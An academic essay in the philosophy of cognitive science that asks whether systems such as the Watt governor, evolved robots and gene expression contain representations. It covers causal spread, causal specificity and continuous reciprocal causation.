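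The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), agrees that correlation is not enough. He holds that representation involves three things: what is represented, the state that represents it, and a user, which is a process that relies on the state's information to perform its own function. In the governor, the user is the throttle valve. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt inserted the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form that could. The arm angle's function is therefore to carry information about the speed.

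If the arm angle represents the spindle's speed because of its function, it can still do so when it lags behind the speed. Bechtel cites Ruth Millikan's argument that a state can have a function that it seldom or never fulfils. For example, an instrument designed to detect radiation leaks might only ever give false alarms, but those alarms would still represent leaks. Just after the spindle's speed jumps from 5 to 6, the arms are still at 38°, the resting angle for a speed of 5. On Bechtel's account, the angle briefly misrepresents the speed, so the throttle stays open too wide.

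Van Gelder's argument from the lag therefore fails. It would also disqualify nerve signals about the position of a person's arm as representations, since those signals lag too.

But Bechtel's account may count too many things as representations. The valve's opening also depends on the engine's speed, and Watt designed it that way so that the steam supply would vary with the speed. By the same reasoning, the opening represents the speed for whatever the steam drives. Without some restriction, every link in a well-designed causal chain will represent the links before it.

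One possible restriction is Haugeland's condition that the system must adjust to things that are not always present. The governor does not meet this condition, because the engine is always there. Marstaller and colleagues' measure R gives a similar result, since R for the engine's speed is zero whether we count the arms or the spindle as the governor's sensor. If the arms are the sensor, the governor has no other inner state that could add information. If the spindle is the sensor, the spindle's speed already determines the engine's speed. The arm angle is at most a weak stand-in, in Clark's sense.

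### An angle that is both cause and effect

Van Gelder's deepest objection concerns the feedback loop, in which the arm angle and the engine's speed continuously determine each other's behaviour. He considers this relationship too subtle for the notion of representation, which he calls "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool".

Bechtel replies that a state can stand in for something while being coupled to it and helping to change it. For example, a car's speed moves the speedometer needle, and a driver who sees that the needle is too high eases off the accelerator, so the needle also affects the speed. We still say that the needle represents the speed. Drivers look at the needle only now and then, whereas the governor's arms affect the throttle all the time, but the needle would still represent the speed if a driver never looked away.

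Feedback does not prevent us from distinguishing the parts either. Bechtel compares the governor with fermentation, by which cells extract energy from sugar. Its reactions form loops, because some produce substances that others consume. Biochemists can still identify the separate reactions, and they describe some components as carrying information. The availability of the molecule ADP, for instance, indicates that the cell needs more energy. Bechtel argues that the governor is no more tightly coupled than fermentation. Its three components work on different principles. Steam pressure and the resistance of the load set the flywheel's speed, centrifugal force sets the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage sets the valve.

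Weinberger examines the loop with causal models, diagrams in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first directly influences the second. Over short periods, the arrows run from the engine's speed to the arm angle, from the angle to the turning force of the steam, and from that force and the workload to the rate at which the speed changes. The speed at one moment therefore affects the angle, which affects the speed at later moments. Both influences operate all the time, as van Gelder says, but the model still separates them.

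The causal order is different over periods long enough for the engine to settle after each change. The turning force of the steam must balance the workload, because otherwise the engine would still be speeding up or slowing down. The workload therefore determines the force of the steam, which determines the angle and the speed at which the engine settles. So the angle, which is a cause of the steam supply in the short-term model, is an effect of it in the long-term model.

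Weinberger also corrects the usual description of the governor as a device that keeps an engine's speed constant. A heavier load requires more steam and so a wider throttle. The throttle widens only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. Suppose a new loom requires 10 more units of turning force, and the governor supplies 50 more units for each radian per second the engine slows. The engine will then settle 0.2 radians per second below its earlier speed. Weinberger accepts that such differences are usually small, but the governor could not adjust the throttle to a new load without them.

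These results make it harder to say what the angle represents. When the engine has settled, a smaller angle goes with a lower speed, a heavier load and a greater supply of steam. Bechtel says the angle represents the speed, because Watt put the arms there to register it. But the arms also adjust the steam, so we could equally treat the angle as an instruction to the valve. This uncertainty doesn't show that the angle has no content, since the content of the frog's response to moving spots is also in dispute.

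The loop limits what an experimenter can learn by holding one part fixed. If an engineer clamps the arms at 38°, the throttle stays where it is, and a heavier load slows the engine without any correction. Clamping the arms shows what they contribute, but it also stops the regulation the engineer wanted to explain. Weinberger notes that fixing either the speed or the angle breaks the loop. An experimenter can change the workload, the length of the arms or, in principle, gravity without breaking the loop.

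The governor is a poor example for showing that coupled systems lack privileged elements. Van Gelder and Bechtel disagree about whether anything in it represents the engine's speed, but both consider the same candidate, the arms. The arms are easy to identify even though the governor and the engine affect each other, but this may not be true of parts that influence one another inside a single system.

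### A description that may be idle

Van Gelder also argues that we should describe a system in terms of representations only if this helps to explain something, and he points out that standard explanations of the governor never mention them. Bechtel answers that it doesn't matter whether an explanation uses the word. Van Gelder's own explanation describes how the arms rise as the engine speeds up and thereby close the valve. Bechtel thinks we understand why this works only if we see that the angle of the arms registers the engine's speed. He thinks people leave this unsaid because the device is so simple, but that they would point it out first to someone who did not understand it.

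Anthony Chemero takes an intermediate position in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance* (2000). He allows that the arm angle can be described as a representation, but he thinks the equations already predict what the arms and the engine will do, and that the description adds nothing to those predictions.

*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) describes the governor in terms of active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing errors in prediction. If these terms can describe even a governor, the fact that they can also describe a brain is only weak evidence that the brain contains representations.

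Chemero is right about prediction, but we may also want an explanation to do other things. For example, an engineer may want to know what could replace the arms. The equation for θ is little help, because it describes swinging weights. Any device that registers the speed and passes it to the valve in a usable form would work, such as an electric sensor with a motor. This answer is close to Bechtel's description, and it shows what Watt's governor has in common with electronic ones that work on different physical principles.

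The engineer needs only a modest notion of representation for this purpose and could call the arms a sensor, as Weinberger does. Van Gelder's objection that representation adds nothing is therefore fair against richer descriptions, such as that the governor knows how fast the engine is turning, but not against the claim that the angle of the arms registers the speed for the valve.

### From engines to minds

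Even if the governor contained no representations, minds might still contain them. Van Gelder suggested that cognitive systems may be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, an abstract computer. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, accepts that the governor is not representational but doubts that we can learn much about cognition from this. A Turing machine is a mathematical object, and other members of its class have been proved equivalent to it, but we have no comparable definition for deciding which systems resemble the governor, a physical device, in the relevant way.

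Eliasmith also sees no biological reason to use governors as the basic units of a model of cognition, the way connectionists use artificial neurons, so the governor can serve only as an illustration. He adds that its lessons, for example that different kinds of system can perform the same task, were already familiar from connectionism.

Eliasmith also finds a contradiction in van Gelder's position. Van Gelder allows dynamical models of cognition to include representations, which might be trajectories through a state space or attractors, the states a system tends towards. Eliasmith asks why the governor would not then count as representational. The resting angle of its arms at a fixed speed is an attractor. Van Gelder could reply that only some attractors stand for anything, but he would need a criterion that excludes this one, and neither the lag nor the feedback loop provides it.

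Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio make a different objection in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They argue that the governor's task is not "representation-hungry", meaning that it doesn't involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, or features that have no simple physical mark. The engine is always present, and its speed acts directly on the spindle. By contrast, deciding whether to move abroad involves possible futures, and picking out the valuable objects in a house involves a feature with no simple mark, because valuable objects need not look or feel alike. The fact that the governor works without representations gives us little reason to expect that people could do these other tasks without them.

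This objection limits what we can conclude from the governor, but we still need to examine each task to find out what it requires. Some of the simulated networks in the Pong study succeeded by retaining only something about the hidden ball's end point, even though hiding the ball seems to make the task representation-hungry. Bechtel credits van Gelder and his allies with making us ask whether a given explanation needs higher-level representations, such as concepts, even if some tasks require them.

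Other devices combine continuous feedback with richer representations. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac argues that opponents of representation rely too heavily on intuitions about simple systems like the governor. He suggests comparing cognition with the MONIAC, a computer that models a national economy with flowing water. Its flows change continuously and affect one another, and they stand for economic quantities such as taxes and savings.

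Cruise control in a car is closer to Watt's device. According to Weinberger, the governor adjusts the turning force F of the steam in proportion to how far the speed ω is from some reference speed ω*:

F = k(ω* − ω) + b,

where k and b are constants. Nothing inside the governor corresponds to ω*. Cruise control also adds up the past deviations from the speed that the driver has set:

F = k(ω* − ω) + k′ ∫ (ω* − ω) dt,

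where F is now the turning force from the car's engine and k′ is another constant. When the car starts to climb a hill and slows down, the running total keeps growing until the speed is back to ω*. The total then supplies the extra force that the hill requires, so the car can hold exactly the same speed as before. To do this, the controller must keep track of both the target and the past deviations. Its running total depends on events that are already over and that the current speed does not reveal, which makes it a better candidate for a representation than the arm angle. An engineer can also identify the part that stores it, even though the controller and the car are in a feedback loop just as the governor and the steam engine are.

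## Causes outside the nervous system and the search for a representing part

A representing part is harder to identify when much of what makes a behaviour successful comes from the body or the surroundings. In such cases, there may be no inner part that does what we would expect a representation to do.

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, describe a robot of this kind. It hung from a moving frame in an arena with dark walls. It had a camera, but its controller received only the average brightness of three round patches of the image. The team fixed two pieces of white paper to one wall, a rectangle 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high and a triangle of the same width and height. They bred controllers over successive generations, favouring those that steered the robot to the triangle and away from the rectangle. Each controller was a small network of simulated neurons. Its artificial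 genes specified the network's connections and the size and position of the patches, so the network and its visual input evolved together. After about 15 generations, some robots approached the triangle and ignored the rectangle from all four starting positions.

The best controller used only two of the patches. It drove the robot straight ahead when the second patch was bright and the first was dark, and otherwise it mostly turned the robot on the spot. The robot often locked on to an edge of the rectangle and moved towards it, but then both patches became bright and the robot turned away towards the triangle. Approaching the triangle also made the first patch bright. But because of where the patches lay relative to the triangle's shape, a slight turn made the first patch dark again while the second stayed bright, so the robot carried on almost straight.

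At a given moment, the two signals may be the same whether the robot faces an edge of the rectangle or the triangle. They differ between the shapes only as the robot moves, and the difference depends on where the patches are. If an engineer moved the patches without changing the network, the robot would probably no longer be able to tell the shapes apart. Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, discuss why internal representations are hard to identify in vision systems that evolved this way.

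### When causal spread matters

Michael Wheeler and Andy Clark use the term "causal spread" for the discovery that a phenomenon depends on factors outside the system that people thought responsible for it. Whether something counts as causal spread therefore depends on what people believed before, as Wheeler points out in *Traits, Genes, and Coding* (2007).

Causal spread is often harmless. For example, Harvey and colleagues found that controllers that worked well in daylight did badly under artificial light at night, and vice versa. The robot's success thus depended on the lighting, but the placement of the patches, not the lighting, explains how it told a triangle from a rectangle. Wheeler calls causal spread non-trivial when the additional factors account for a distinctive feature of the phenomenon, so that a good explanation has to include them.

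Wheeler (2005), in *Friends Reunited?*, counts the spread of causes behind behaviour as non-trivial if factors outside the nervous system account for the kind of richness and flexibility that we normally associate with control by representations. A robot telling two shapes apart is a modest example, since we might have expected it to compare an inner description of each shape with what it saw.

### The analogy with genes

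Wheeler and Clark (1999), in *Genic representation*, compare neural states to genes. Genes help produce the form of a body and neural states help produce behaviour, in both cases alongside many other causes. Yet biologists commonly say genes code for traits. If they are right, neural states may also represent despite depending on the body and the environment.

Mississippi alligators show how much development can depend on causes other than genes. They lay their eggs in nests of rotting vegetation, which gives off heat. Cooler eggs produce females and warmer eggs produce males, so we need the temperature as well as the genes to explain an alligator's sex. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argue that only the whole network of interactions specifies what a cell is like. They say that people who think DNA contains this information confuse "essential participation with unique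 responsibility".

Wheeler replies that something can code for an outcome even if it needs other causes to produce it. A computer program written in C, for example, is almost useless without a working operating system, but it still contains instructions. Maturana and Varela's argument succeeds only against a very demanding view of coding, which Wheeler and Clark call strong instructionism. On this view, an element codes for an outcome only if it fully specifies the outcome's distinctive features, so that someone who knew everything about the element could in principle predict those features from it alone. Some scientists have written as if DNA met this standard. In 1988, for example, Charles DeLisi described the chromosomes of a fertilised egg as the complete set of instructions for development.

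DNA does not meet the standard, because we can't predict an alligator's sex from the complete DNA sequence of its egg. But the standard is too strict, because it also excludes ordinary programs. We can't predict what a computer will do from the C program alone.

Wheeler accepts one claim of strong instructionism, that there must be some asymmetry between the element that codes and the background against which it works. He therefore tests each account of coding by asking whether it would also include causes such as gravity or temperature, which he thinks we could not reasonably treat as representations. This test relies on a prior judgement about which causes obviously do not represent. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar would drop a closely related requirement, at least for organisms whose cells have nuclei, because he thinks no respectable concept of genetic information satisfies it. Wheeler's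 test is still fair for any account meant to single out some causes from the rest.

### Covariation, parameters and selection

On one simple account, an element represents an outcome if changes in the element cause systematic changes in the outcome. If we could vary an animal's genes and hold everything else fixed, its traits would vary with its genes. But if we held an alligator's genes fixed and varied the temperature of the nest, its sex would vary with the temperature. The robot raises the same problem, because an engineer could change its path by altering the network or by moving the patches.

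If covariation were enough for coding, genes would also have contents that biologists would not accept. The drug thalidomide can cause a human embryo to grow only rudimentary limbs, so by this standard the human genome would contain an instruction to grow such limbs on exposure to thalidomide.

Another suggestion is that genes code for traits by setting the parameters of development, much as chain length is a parameter of a swing's motion. However, the temperature of an alligator's nest also sets a parameter of development, and the position of each patch sets a parameter of the robot's behaviour. This suggestion counts too many causes as coding for traits, for the same reason that covariation does.

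An appeal to natural selection looks more promising. On this account, a gene codes for a trait if selection favoured the gene because it produced that trait. This allows for error. A gene that selection favoured for producing long legs still codes for long legs even if something interferes and the animal grows short ones. The philosopher Kim Sterelny uses the same idea to distinguish a snow gum's genes from the wind and snow that also affect its growth, since only the genes exist because of their effects on the tree.

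Wheeler argues that selection is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gene to code for a trait. To show that it isn't necessary, he imagines a gene for blue eyes that sits close to a gene for a thick coat, so that animals inherit the two together. If thick coats help the animals survive and blue eyes make no difference, the gene for blue eyes will spread even though selection never favoured it for its own effect. We would still say that it codes for blue eyes, if genes code for traits at all.

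To show that selection is not sufficient, he borrows an example from the philosopher Matteo Mameli. In an imaginary species of genetically identical butterflies, each female lays her eggs on the kind of plant she hatched on. One female mistakenly lays hers on a new kind of plant, which makes her offspring larger and fitter. Those offspring lay their own eggs on the new kind of plant, and their descendants eventually replace all the other butterflies. Selection has favoured the new plant because of its effect on size, but it would be odd to say that the plant codes for size.

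The robot raises a similar difficulty without relying on an imaginary case. Harvey and colleagues selected the network and the patch positions together, for their joint effect on behaviour. This history gives us no reason to say that the network represents something and the patch positions do not.

### Arbitrariness and homuncularity

Wheeler uses the way cells make proteins as an example of what these accounts lack. A cell first copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), a chain of chemical units that work in groups of three, called codons. The mRNA then passes through a ribosome, which builds the protein. For each codon, the ribosome takes the amino acid from a matching molecule of transfer RNA (tRNA) and adds it to the growing protein. Each codon normally leads to one particular amino acid, but biologists know of no convincing physical or chemical reason why the pairings could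 not have been different.

He takes the condition of arbitrariness from this process. An element meets it if a thing's ability to do the element's job depends on its capacity to carry particular information, when the system organises and exploits it in the right way, rather than on other physical properties such as shape or weight.

Suppose Wheeler uses a book to hold his office door open. Anything heavy enough that didn't block the doorway could do the same job, so the book does not meet the condition and represents nothing. But he first had to choose a suitable book from his shelf, and some state of his brain guided the choice. Another neural state could have guided it only if it too carried relevant information, for example that the book was heavy enough. The neural state therefore meets the condition.

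The other condition is homuncularity. A system is homuncular if we can usefully divide it into communicating subsystems, each of which performs a well-defined subtask that contributes to an outcome of the whole system. Some subsystems produce information and others consume it, although none of them needs to understand it. In protein synthesis, the machinery that makes mRNA produces the information, and the ribosomes and tRNA consume it.

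A plant that flowers when the days grow longer illustrates why Wheeler needs both conditions. Another signal could have triggered the flowering, so day length seems to meet the arbitrariness condition. The plant also contains something that responds to the signal. But nothing produced the longer days in order to signal the plant to flower, so there is no producer and day length does not represent flowering.

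Wheeler claims that causal covariation, arbitrariness and homuncularity are each necessary for representation and together sufficient. He rejects Haugeland's further condition that a representation must belong to a general scheme, arguing that a scheme makes a system of representations more powerful but does not make it representational. The Watt governor seems to meet Wheeler's conditions, because an electric sensor could replace the arms and the valve uses what the arms register. Anyone who thinks the governor has no representations should therefore doubt that the conditions are sufficient.

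In the robot, the conditions distinguish the position of a patch from the signal that comes from it. The position matters because of how it relates to the geometry of the triangle, so it does not meet the condition of arbitrariness, and neither does the weight of the book. For the signal, one computer averaged the brightness of each patch, turned it into a number from 0 to 15 and sent it to a second computer, which ran the network. Any other code that the network could use would have worked, so the signal is arbitrary. The number also has a producer, a consumer and a plausible content, the brightness of the patch.

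The robot's dependence on its "eye" is thus compatible with inner representations, but these need not represent triangles. As Harvey and colleagues describe the network, nothing in it stands for a triangle.

### Are maps arbitrary?

The arbitrariness condition may seem to exclude maps. A street map is useful because the layout of its lines matches the layout of the streets, and layout seems to be an ordinary physical property. If the condition excludes maps, it presumably also excludes structural representations in the brain.

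Wheeler considers a similar objection about words such as "meow", which sound like what they mean. He answers that French and English speakers pronounce the word differently, and that the different sounds count as the same word because they all carry the information that this is a sound cats make. We could say something similar about maps. A paper map, a phone map and a raised-line map for blind readers differ physically, but all carry information about the same streets.

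This reply is incomplete, because the three maps still share a layout. A walker who treats distances on the map as distances on the ground needs a map with the right layout. We could replace the map with something different, such as a table of the distances between junctions, only if we may also change how the walker reads it.

However, the same is true of mRNA. A tRNA molecule recognises a codon because the two fit together chemically. As long as a cell keeps its existing tRNA, only codons with the right chemistry can add a given amino acid to a protein. The code is arbitrary only in the sense that different tRNA molecules could have paired codons with other amino acids. If we allow this kind of change in the consumer for mRNA, we should also allow it for maps, and both then meet the condition, whereas if we don't allow it, neither meets it.

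The arbitrariness condition therefore does not exclude maps if we interpret it as Wheeler's own example requires. But this interpretation makes it quite weak, since almost anything could carry information for a consumer built to read it. Much then depends on homuncularity, because we have to establish that the system contains such a consumer.

### If mRNA codes and DNA does not

Wheeler's account implies that mRNA codes for proteins but DNA does not, because DNA has no producer. Cells make new DNA by copying old DNA, and he does not count copying as encoding. He also does not accept natural selection as the producer, because he has argued that an element can code for something without having been selected for it.

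He compares DNA with the pattern of light on a person's retina. This pattern affects what the person does, but the person's goals also help to shape the inner states that direct movement. We should therefore say that those inner states, not the retinal pattern, code for the action. Similarly, the cells of animals and plants edit the first RNA copy of a gene before they use it, and may splice the same copy in different ways to make different proteins.

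The comparison is less convincing for bacteria, whose mRNA is a direct copy of the DNA. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, notes that the units of the original correspond one to one with those of the copy both when a cell copies DNA into new DNA and when a bacterium copies DNA into mRNA. It is hard to see why only one of these processes should count as encoding. Wheeler extends his conclusion to bacteria mainly to avoid separate accounts for different organisms. This is a weak reason, since bacteria lack the editing and splicing that supported the conclusion.

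The result also fits poorly with the original purpose of talk about coding, which was to explain what makes genes special. Wheeler wanted his account to exclude gravity and temperature, but it excludes genes too. Shea (2012), in *Inherited Representations are Read in Development*, argues instead that DNA carries representational content because of its role in natural selection, and that organisms read this content as they develop.

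This is a reason to doubt that every representation needs a producer that does more than copy. But anyone who drops this requirement needs another way to rule out the length of the day as a representation, since Wheeler rules it out only because it has no producer.

Even mRNA may code for less than we might expect. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that ordering an extra-large pizza may make the delivery late, but it is still not an order for a late delivery. A message's content need not include all of its effects. Wheeler accepts that, by default, we should say that mRNA codes only for proteins and not for traits such as eye colour. The content of a neural signal may likewise include much less than the behaviour it helps to cause. The robot's signals, for example, represent brightness and not triangles.

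### Causal specificity

We could also privilege some causes over others by comparing how finely they control an effect. The philosopher James Woodward calls this causal specificity and illustrates it with a radio (discussed in Burnston and Tramacere 2023, *Distributed loci of control*). The power switch determines only whether there is any sound, while the tuning dial determines which station we hear. Both are necessary, but the dial has the more specific influence.

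A cause is highly specific to an effect if both can take many states and those states match closely. This means that each state of the cause leads to only one state of the effect, few states of the cause lead to the same state of the effect, and most states of the effect can result from some state of the cause. In 2015, Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed an information-theoretic measure of specificity. In these terms, knowing the setting of a dial that is equally likely to select any of 16 stations removes 4 bits of uncertainty about which station we hear, whereas knowing the position of a switch that is equally likely to be on or off removes only 1 bit of uncertainty about whether there is sound.

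DNA is highly specific by this standard. A protein 100 amino acids long could have about 10^130 different sequences, because each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, and changes to the DNA could in principle produce any of them. Splicing is much less specific. Weber notes that splicing can produce several hundred different proteins from some genes, which is still far fewer than changes to the DNA could produce. The temperature of an alligator's nest selects between only two sexes. However, Griffiths and colleagues point out that if we count only the variation that actually occurs, splicing is sometimes more specific than DNA.

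High specificity alone still includes too many causes. Weber's example is tRNA. If we could keep changing which amino acid goes with which codon while a ribosome worked, we could make the same mRNA produce any sequence of amino acids. The philosopher Kenneth Waters suggests looking for causes that account for actual differences within a population. This excludes tRNA, because its pairings hardly vary among living things, but it also excludes DNA and mRNA when a cell makes only one protein. Immature red blood cells, for example, make only haemoglobin, yet biologists describe the role of genes in them just as they do in other cells.

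Weber therefore considers only changes that are biologically normal, meaning that natural processes such as mutation could cause them and that the organism could survive them. Changing one gene usually meets this condition, but changing what tRNA does would not, because it would alter many proteins at once and kill the cell. Of the causes that can vary normally, DNA and mRNA are the most specific, even in a cell where they do not actually vary. Wheeler and Clark similarly use an organism's normal ecological context to explain why some causes have a special role. Both approaches need a prior view of what is normal to pick out the special causes.

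Causal specificity has some advantages over Wheeler's conditions. It comes in degrees, it treats DNA and mRNA alike, and we can assess it without dividing a system into producers and consumers. In *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021) argue that people too readily conclude from the complexity of development that we cannot distinguish or compare its causes. They discuss the biologist Richard Lewontin's argument that when causes interact, we cannot calculate how much of an effect is due to each. Lewontin seems right, but we can still ask what differences each cause could make while the others stay the same.

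Specificity is not enough for representation. A tuning dial has fine control over a radio without representing the station, and specificity does not explain how anything could misrepresent. High specificity is not necessary either. When researchers transferred a gene involved in mouse eye development to fruit flies and activated it in various parts of their bodies, the flies grew fly eyes there. Wheeler finds it plausible that if this gene codes for anything, it codes for an eye in that place. Yet the gene works much like a switch, which has low specificity. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, considers cases like this, in which the presence of one protein triggers the formation of a whole body part.

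Specificity does not always favour causes inside the nervous system either. The patches in Harvey and colleagues' robot could have many positions and sizes, and small changes to them might well change the robot's path in many ways. Burnston and Tramacere accept that causes inside and outside an organism may both have specific effects on its behaviour, and suggest that mental representation is the inner contribution. This seems too broad without a further condition, because leg length also affects how a person walks but does not stand in for anything. Burnston and Tramacere do require that we can describe the inner and outer contributions independently, even though they interact. This may not be possible if each part continually changes what the others contribute, which would also undermine Wheeler's division into subsystems.

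## Parts that continuously change one another's contribution

An engineer can say what the arms of a Watt governor do without checking what the flywheel and the valve are doing. In a more interdependent system, what one part does may depend on what the others are doing at that moment. We need to know what makes something a separate part before asking whether such a system can contain representations.

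### Components and interfaces

The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms. The air within each room soon reaches an even temperature, but heat passes through the walls so slowly that the rooms take much longer to reach the same temperature. Over a short period, we can study one room and ignore the rest. Over a longer period, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures. Near-decomposability comes in degrees, which in this example depend on how well the walls insulate.

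Haugeland looked instead at how parts make contact. Aizawa, in *Haugeland on Systems*, quotes three definitions that he gave in 1998, which come to this:

- An interface is a point of contact between components where the relevant interactions are "well-defined, reliable, and relatively simple".
- A component is a fairly independent and self-contained portion of a system. It interacts with other components only through interfaces and has no interfaces of the same level inside it.
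- A system is a fairly independent and self-contained whole made of components that interact at interfaces.

Two things can affect each other strongly and still be separate components in this sense, as an amplifier and a loudspeaker are. Everything the loudspeaker does depends on the amplifier, but a cable carries the interaction in a simple form, and the owner can plug in a different loudspeaker.

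Aizawa thinks these definitions suit consumer electronics better than bodies. The muscles that turn the eye left and right do not connect to each other or to the calf muscles, yet anatomy textbooks treat them all as parts of the muscular system. This is a fair objection to Haugeland's account of what unites parts into a system, but we are asking what separates one part from another. In a comment on Aizawa's post, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini describes a relevant test from Carl Craver. Roughly, a part of a mechanism is one of its components if we can change the part by intervening on the whole and change the whole by intervening on the part. A part can pass this test even if its interactions with its neighbours are neither simple nor reliable.

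### Two units with a fixed coupling

Two connected units are enough to show what happens as the interaction between parts gets stronger. Let x and y be their levels of activity, and x′ and y′ the rates at which these levels change:

x′ = −x + cy

y′ = −y + cx.

The first term on the right makes each unit's activity fade, and c is the strength with which each unit excites the other. If c is 0, a unit's activity falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in one unit of time. Adding the two equations, and then subtracting the second from the first, gives

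(x + y)′ = −(1 − c)(x + y)

(x − y)′ = −(1 + c)(x − y).

The sum therefore fades at rate 1 − c and the difference at rate 1 + c. If a brief signal sets x to 1 and leaves y at 0, the activity of the two units then changes as follows.

| Coupling | x and y after 1 unit of time | After 3 units | After 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.37 and 0 | 0.05 and 0 | 0.00 and 0 |
| c = 0.05 | 0.37 and 0.02 | 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.00 and 0.00 |
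| c = 0.9 | 0.53 and 0.38 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.18 and 0.18 |

At c = 0.05, the first unit behaves almost exactly as it would alone, so the pair is nearly decomposable. At c = 0.9, the sum fades at a rate of 0.1, and the pair holds a trace of the signal about ten times longer than either unit could alone. The difference fades at a rate of 1.9, so the two units soon have almost the same activity, and an observer could no longer tell which of them had received the signal. Cutting the connections makes the remaining activity fade at the ordinary rate. The long memory therefore depends on both units, and their sum is the obvious candidate for its vehicle.

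However, even with this tight coupling, each unit always adds 0.9 times its own activity to the other's rate of change, because c is fixed. The pair is no longer nearly decomposable, but it still has an interface in Haugeland's sense, one simple enough that we can describe what each unit does in a single sentence.

### When a unit's effect depends on the others

A unit's contribution varies only if the interactions themselves depend on context. Suppose that the strength of the connections is no longer a fixed number but the activity z of a third unit:

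x′ = −x + zy

y′ = −y + zx.

When z is 0.9, the pair behaves as before. If z is −0.9, the sum fades at a rate of 1.9 and the difference at only 0.1. Three units of time after the signal, x is 0.37 and y is −0.37, so the pair has kept the difference and lost the sum. Increasing y would raise x when z is 0.9 and lower it when z is −0.9, so whether the second unit excites or inhibits the first depends on z.

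The third unit could in turn depend on the other two, as in z′ = −z + xy. Each unit's effect on another would then depend on the third's activity. The equations are still easy to write down, and they stay fixed while the effects change. But in a network of 100 units, the effect of one unit on another could depend on the remaining 98. If each of these is on or off, there are 2^98 possible contexts, or about 3 × 10^29. Many may never occur or make no difference, but an investigator would have to find out which ones matter.

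### The argument from continuous reciprocal causation

In *Being There* (1997), Clark called this kind of entanglement continuous reciprocal causation. Wheeler (2008), in *Minimal Representing*, builds on Clark's definition and describes it as involving many simultaneous interactions and complex feedback loops. Each part's causal contribution helps to determine the contributions of large numbers of other parts and partly depends on them, and these contributions may change radically over time. The three units above influence one another in this way, but they are far too few to meet the definition.

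Wheeler's argument that such causation undermines representation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some systems that produce intelligent behaviour have a great deal of continuous reciprocal causation.
2. The more of it a system has, the harder it becomes to find parts that we can reliably identify again and that keep distinct roles.
3. A system is homuncular only if it has such parts, each with a well-defined subtask.
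4. A system contains representations only if it is homuncular.
5. Therefore, a system with enough continuous reciprocal causation does not contain representations.

The claim about what homuncularity involves is true by Wheeler's definition, so any dispute must concern the other premises. His conclusion is also limited, because he does not think that all intelligent behaviour comes from systems of this kind, and he defends representations in the cases where it does not.

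### Are nervous systems like this?

Wheeler (2001), in *Two threats to representation*, discussed what he called an empirical bet that biological nervous systems will not turn out to have this style of causation, in which parts continuously change one another's contribution. If homuncularity is necessary for representation, anyone who explains fluid, real-time behaviour by representations in the brain has to make this bet.

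Four years later, in *Friends Reunited?*, Wheeler took robots with evolved controllers to show that it is much less clear than we might suppose whether nervous systems have "dangerous levels" of continuous reciprocal causation. Artificial evolution selects controllers for how well the robot performs, so it does not directly favor keeping different tasks in different parts. Wheeler concluded that defenders of representation can resist the threat from causal spread, but that continuous reciprocal causation is "a stern test".

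Both discussions treat the question as empirical. Evolved controllers mainly remove one reason to expect that brains divide into parts with separate jobs, the belief that any working control system must. They cannot show that brains lack this division, because brains have a different history and face different physical constraints. The phrase "dangerous levels" suggests that a nervous system could have some continuous reciprocal causation without losing its subsystems.

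According to Wheeler, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher takes the stronger view that the mechanisms behind real-time bodily action have continuous reciprocal causation and therefore contain no representations, even minimal ones. Wheeler agrees that some real-time action may be like this but sees no good reason to think all of it is. Continuous reciprocal causation seems to make a system flexible on a large scale, but he doubts that it alone can explain how an animal responds to what is relevant in a particular situation. He suggests that it governs the transitions between special-purpose mechanisms, each suited to one kind of situation, and that some of these mechanisms are homuncular.

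Wheeler's examples of homuncular mechanisms are robots. One, modelled on fly vision, steers in real time using separate subsystems. Another, Maja Mataric's robot Toto, navigates with sonar and a compass. If Toto keeps detecting objects close by on its right while its compass bearing stays the same, it records a "right wall". It stores such landmarks as connected nodes and later uses the connections to plan a path. These robots show that a system can act in real time and still have parts that represent. But because engineers designed them, they are weak evidence of how common such parts are in animals.

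Clark mentions that the release of a chemical can cause two networks of neurons to fuse temporarily and behave as one. This radically changes what each network contributes, but it resembles a switch in the value of z, since the networks may have steady roles before and after. Wheeler's argument requires contributions that also depend on large numbers of other parts.

#### Thinking about what is absent

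Clark's objection to examples that involve continuous contact with the environment applies to many cases of reciprocal causation, such as windsurfing, in which the sailor and the rig constantly affect each other. We can learn little from such cases about how people plan a holiday or count the windows of a former home from memory.

An opponent may reply that such detached thinking is rare and that most intelligent behaviour is coping with what is at hand, a reply Clark calls the "cognitive-to-coping shift". He accepts that real-time action comes first in evolution and in a child's development, but denies that this makes detached thinking marginal. The two may even use the same mechanisms, if Grush is right about the circuitry behind athletes' imagery.

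This is a good reply to arguments about coupling between an agent and its surroundings, but it does not answer Wheeler's argument, which also applies to coupling among inner parts. A person sitting in a dark, silent room and planning a holiday may still have a brain whose parts keep changing one another's contributions. Clark leaves this worry about complex inner vehicles to future research.

If detached thinking requires inner stand-ins, and stand-ins require separate subsystems, then we have a reason to expect the brain to contain such subsystems. But someone who is more confident that the brain is thoroughly entangled could instead conclude that stand-ins do not require separate subsystems.

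#### From some cases to all

Kirchhoff (2011), in *Anti-representationalism*, argues that the link between particular demonstrations and a general theory of cognition without representations is too weak. He is right about continuous reciprocal causation, because finding one entangled circuit does not show that other circuits are entangled, let alone that all cognition is. His objection does not apply to Wheeler, who draws no such general conclusion.

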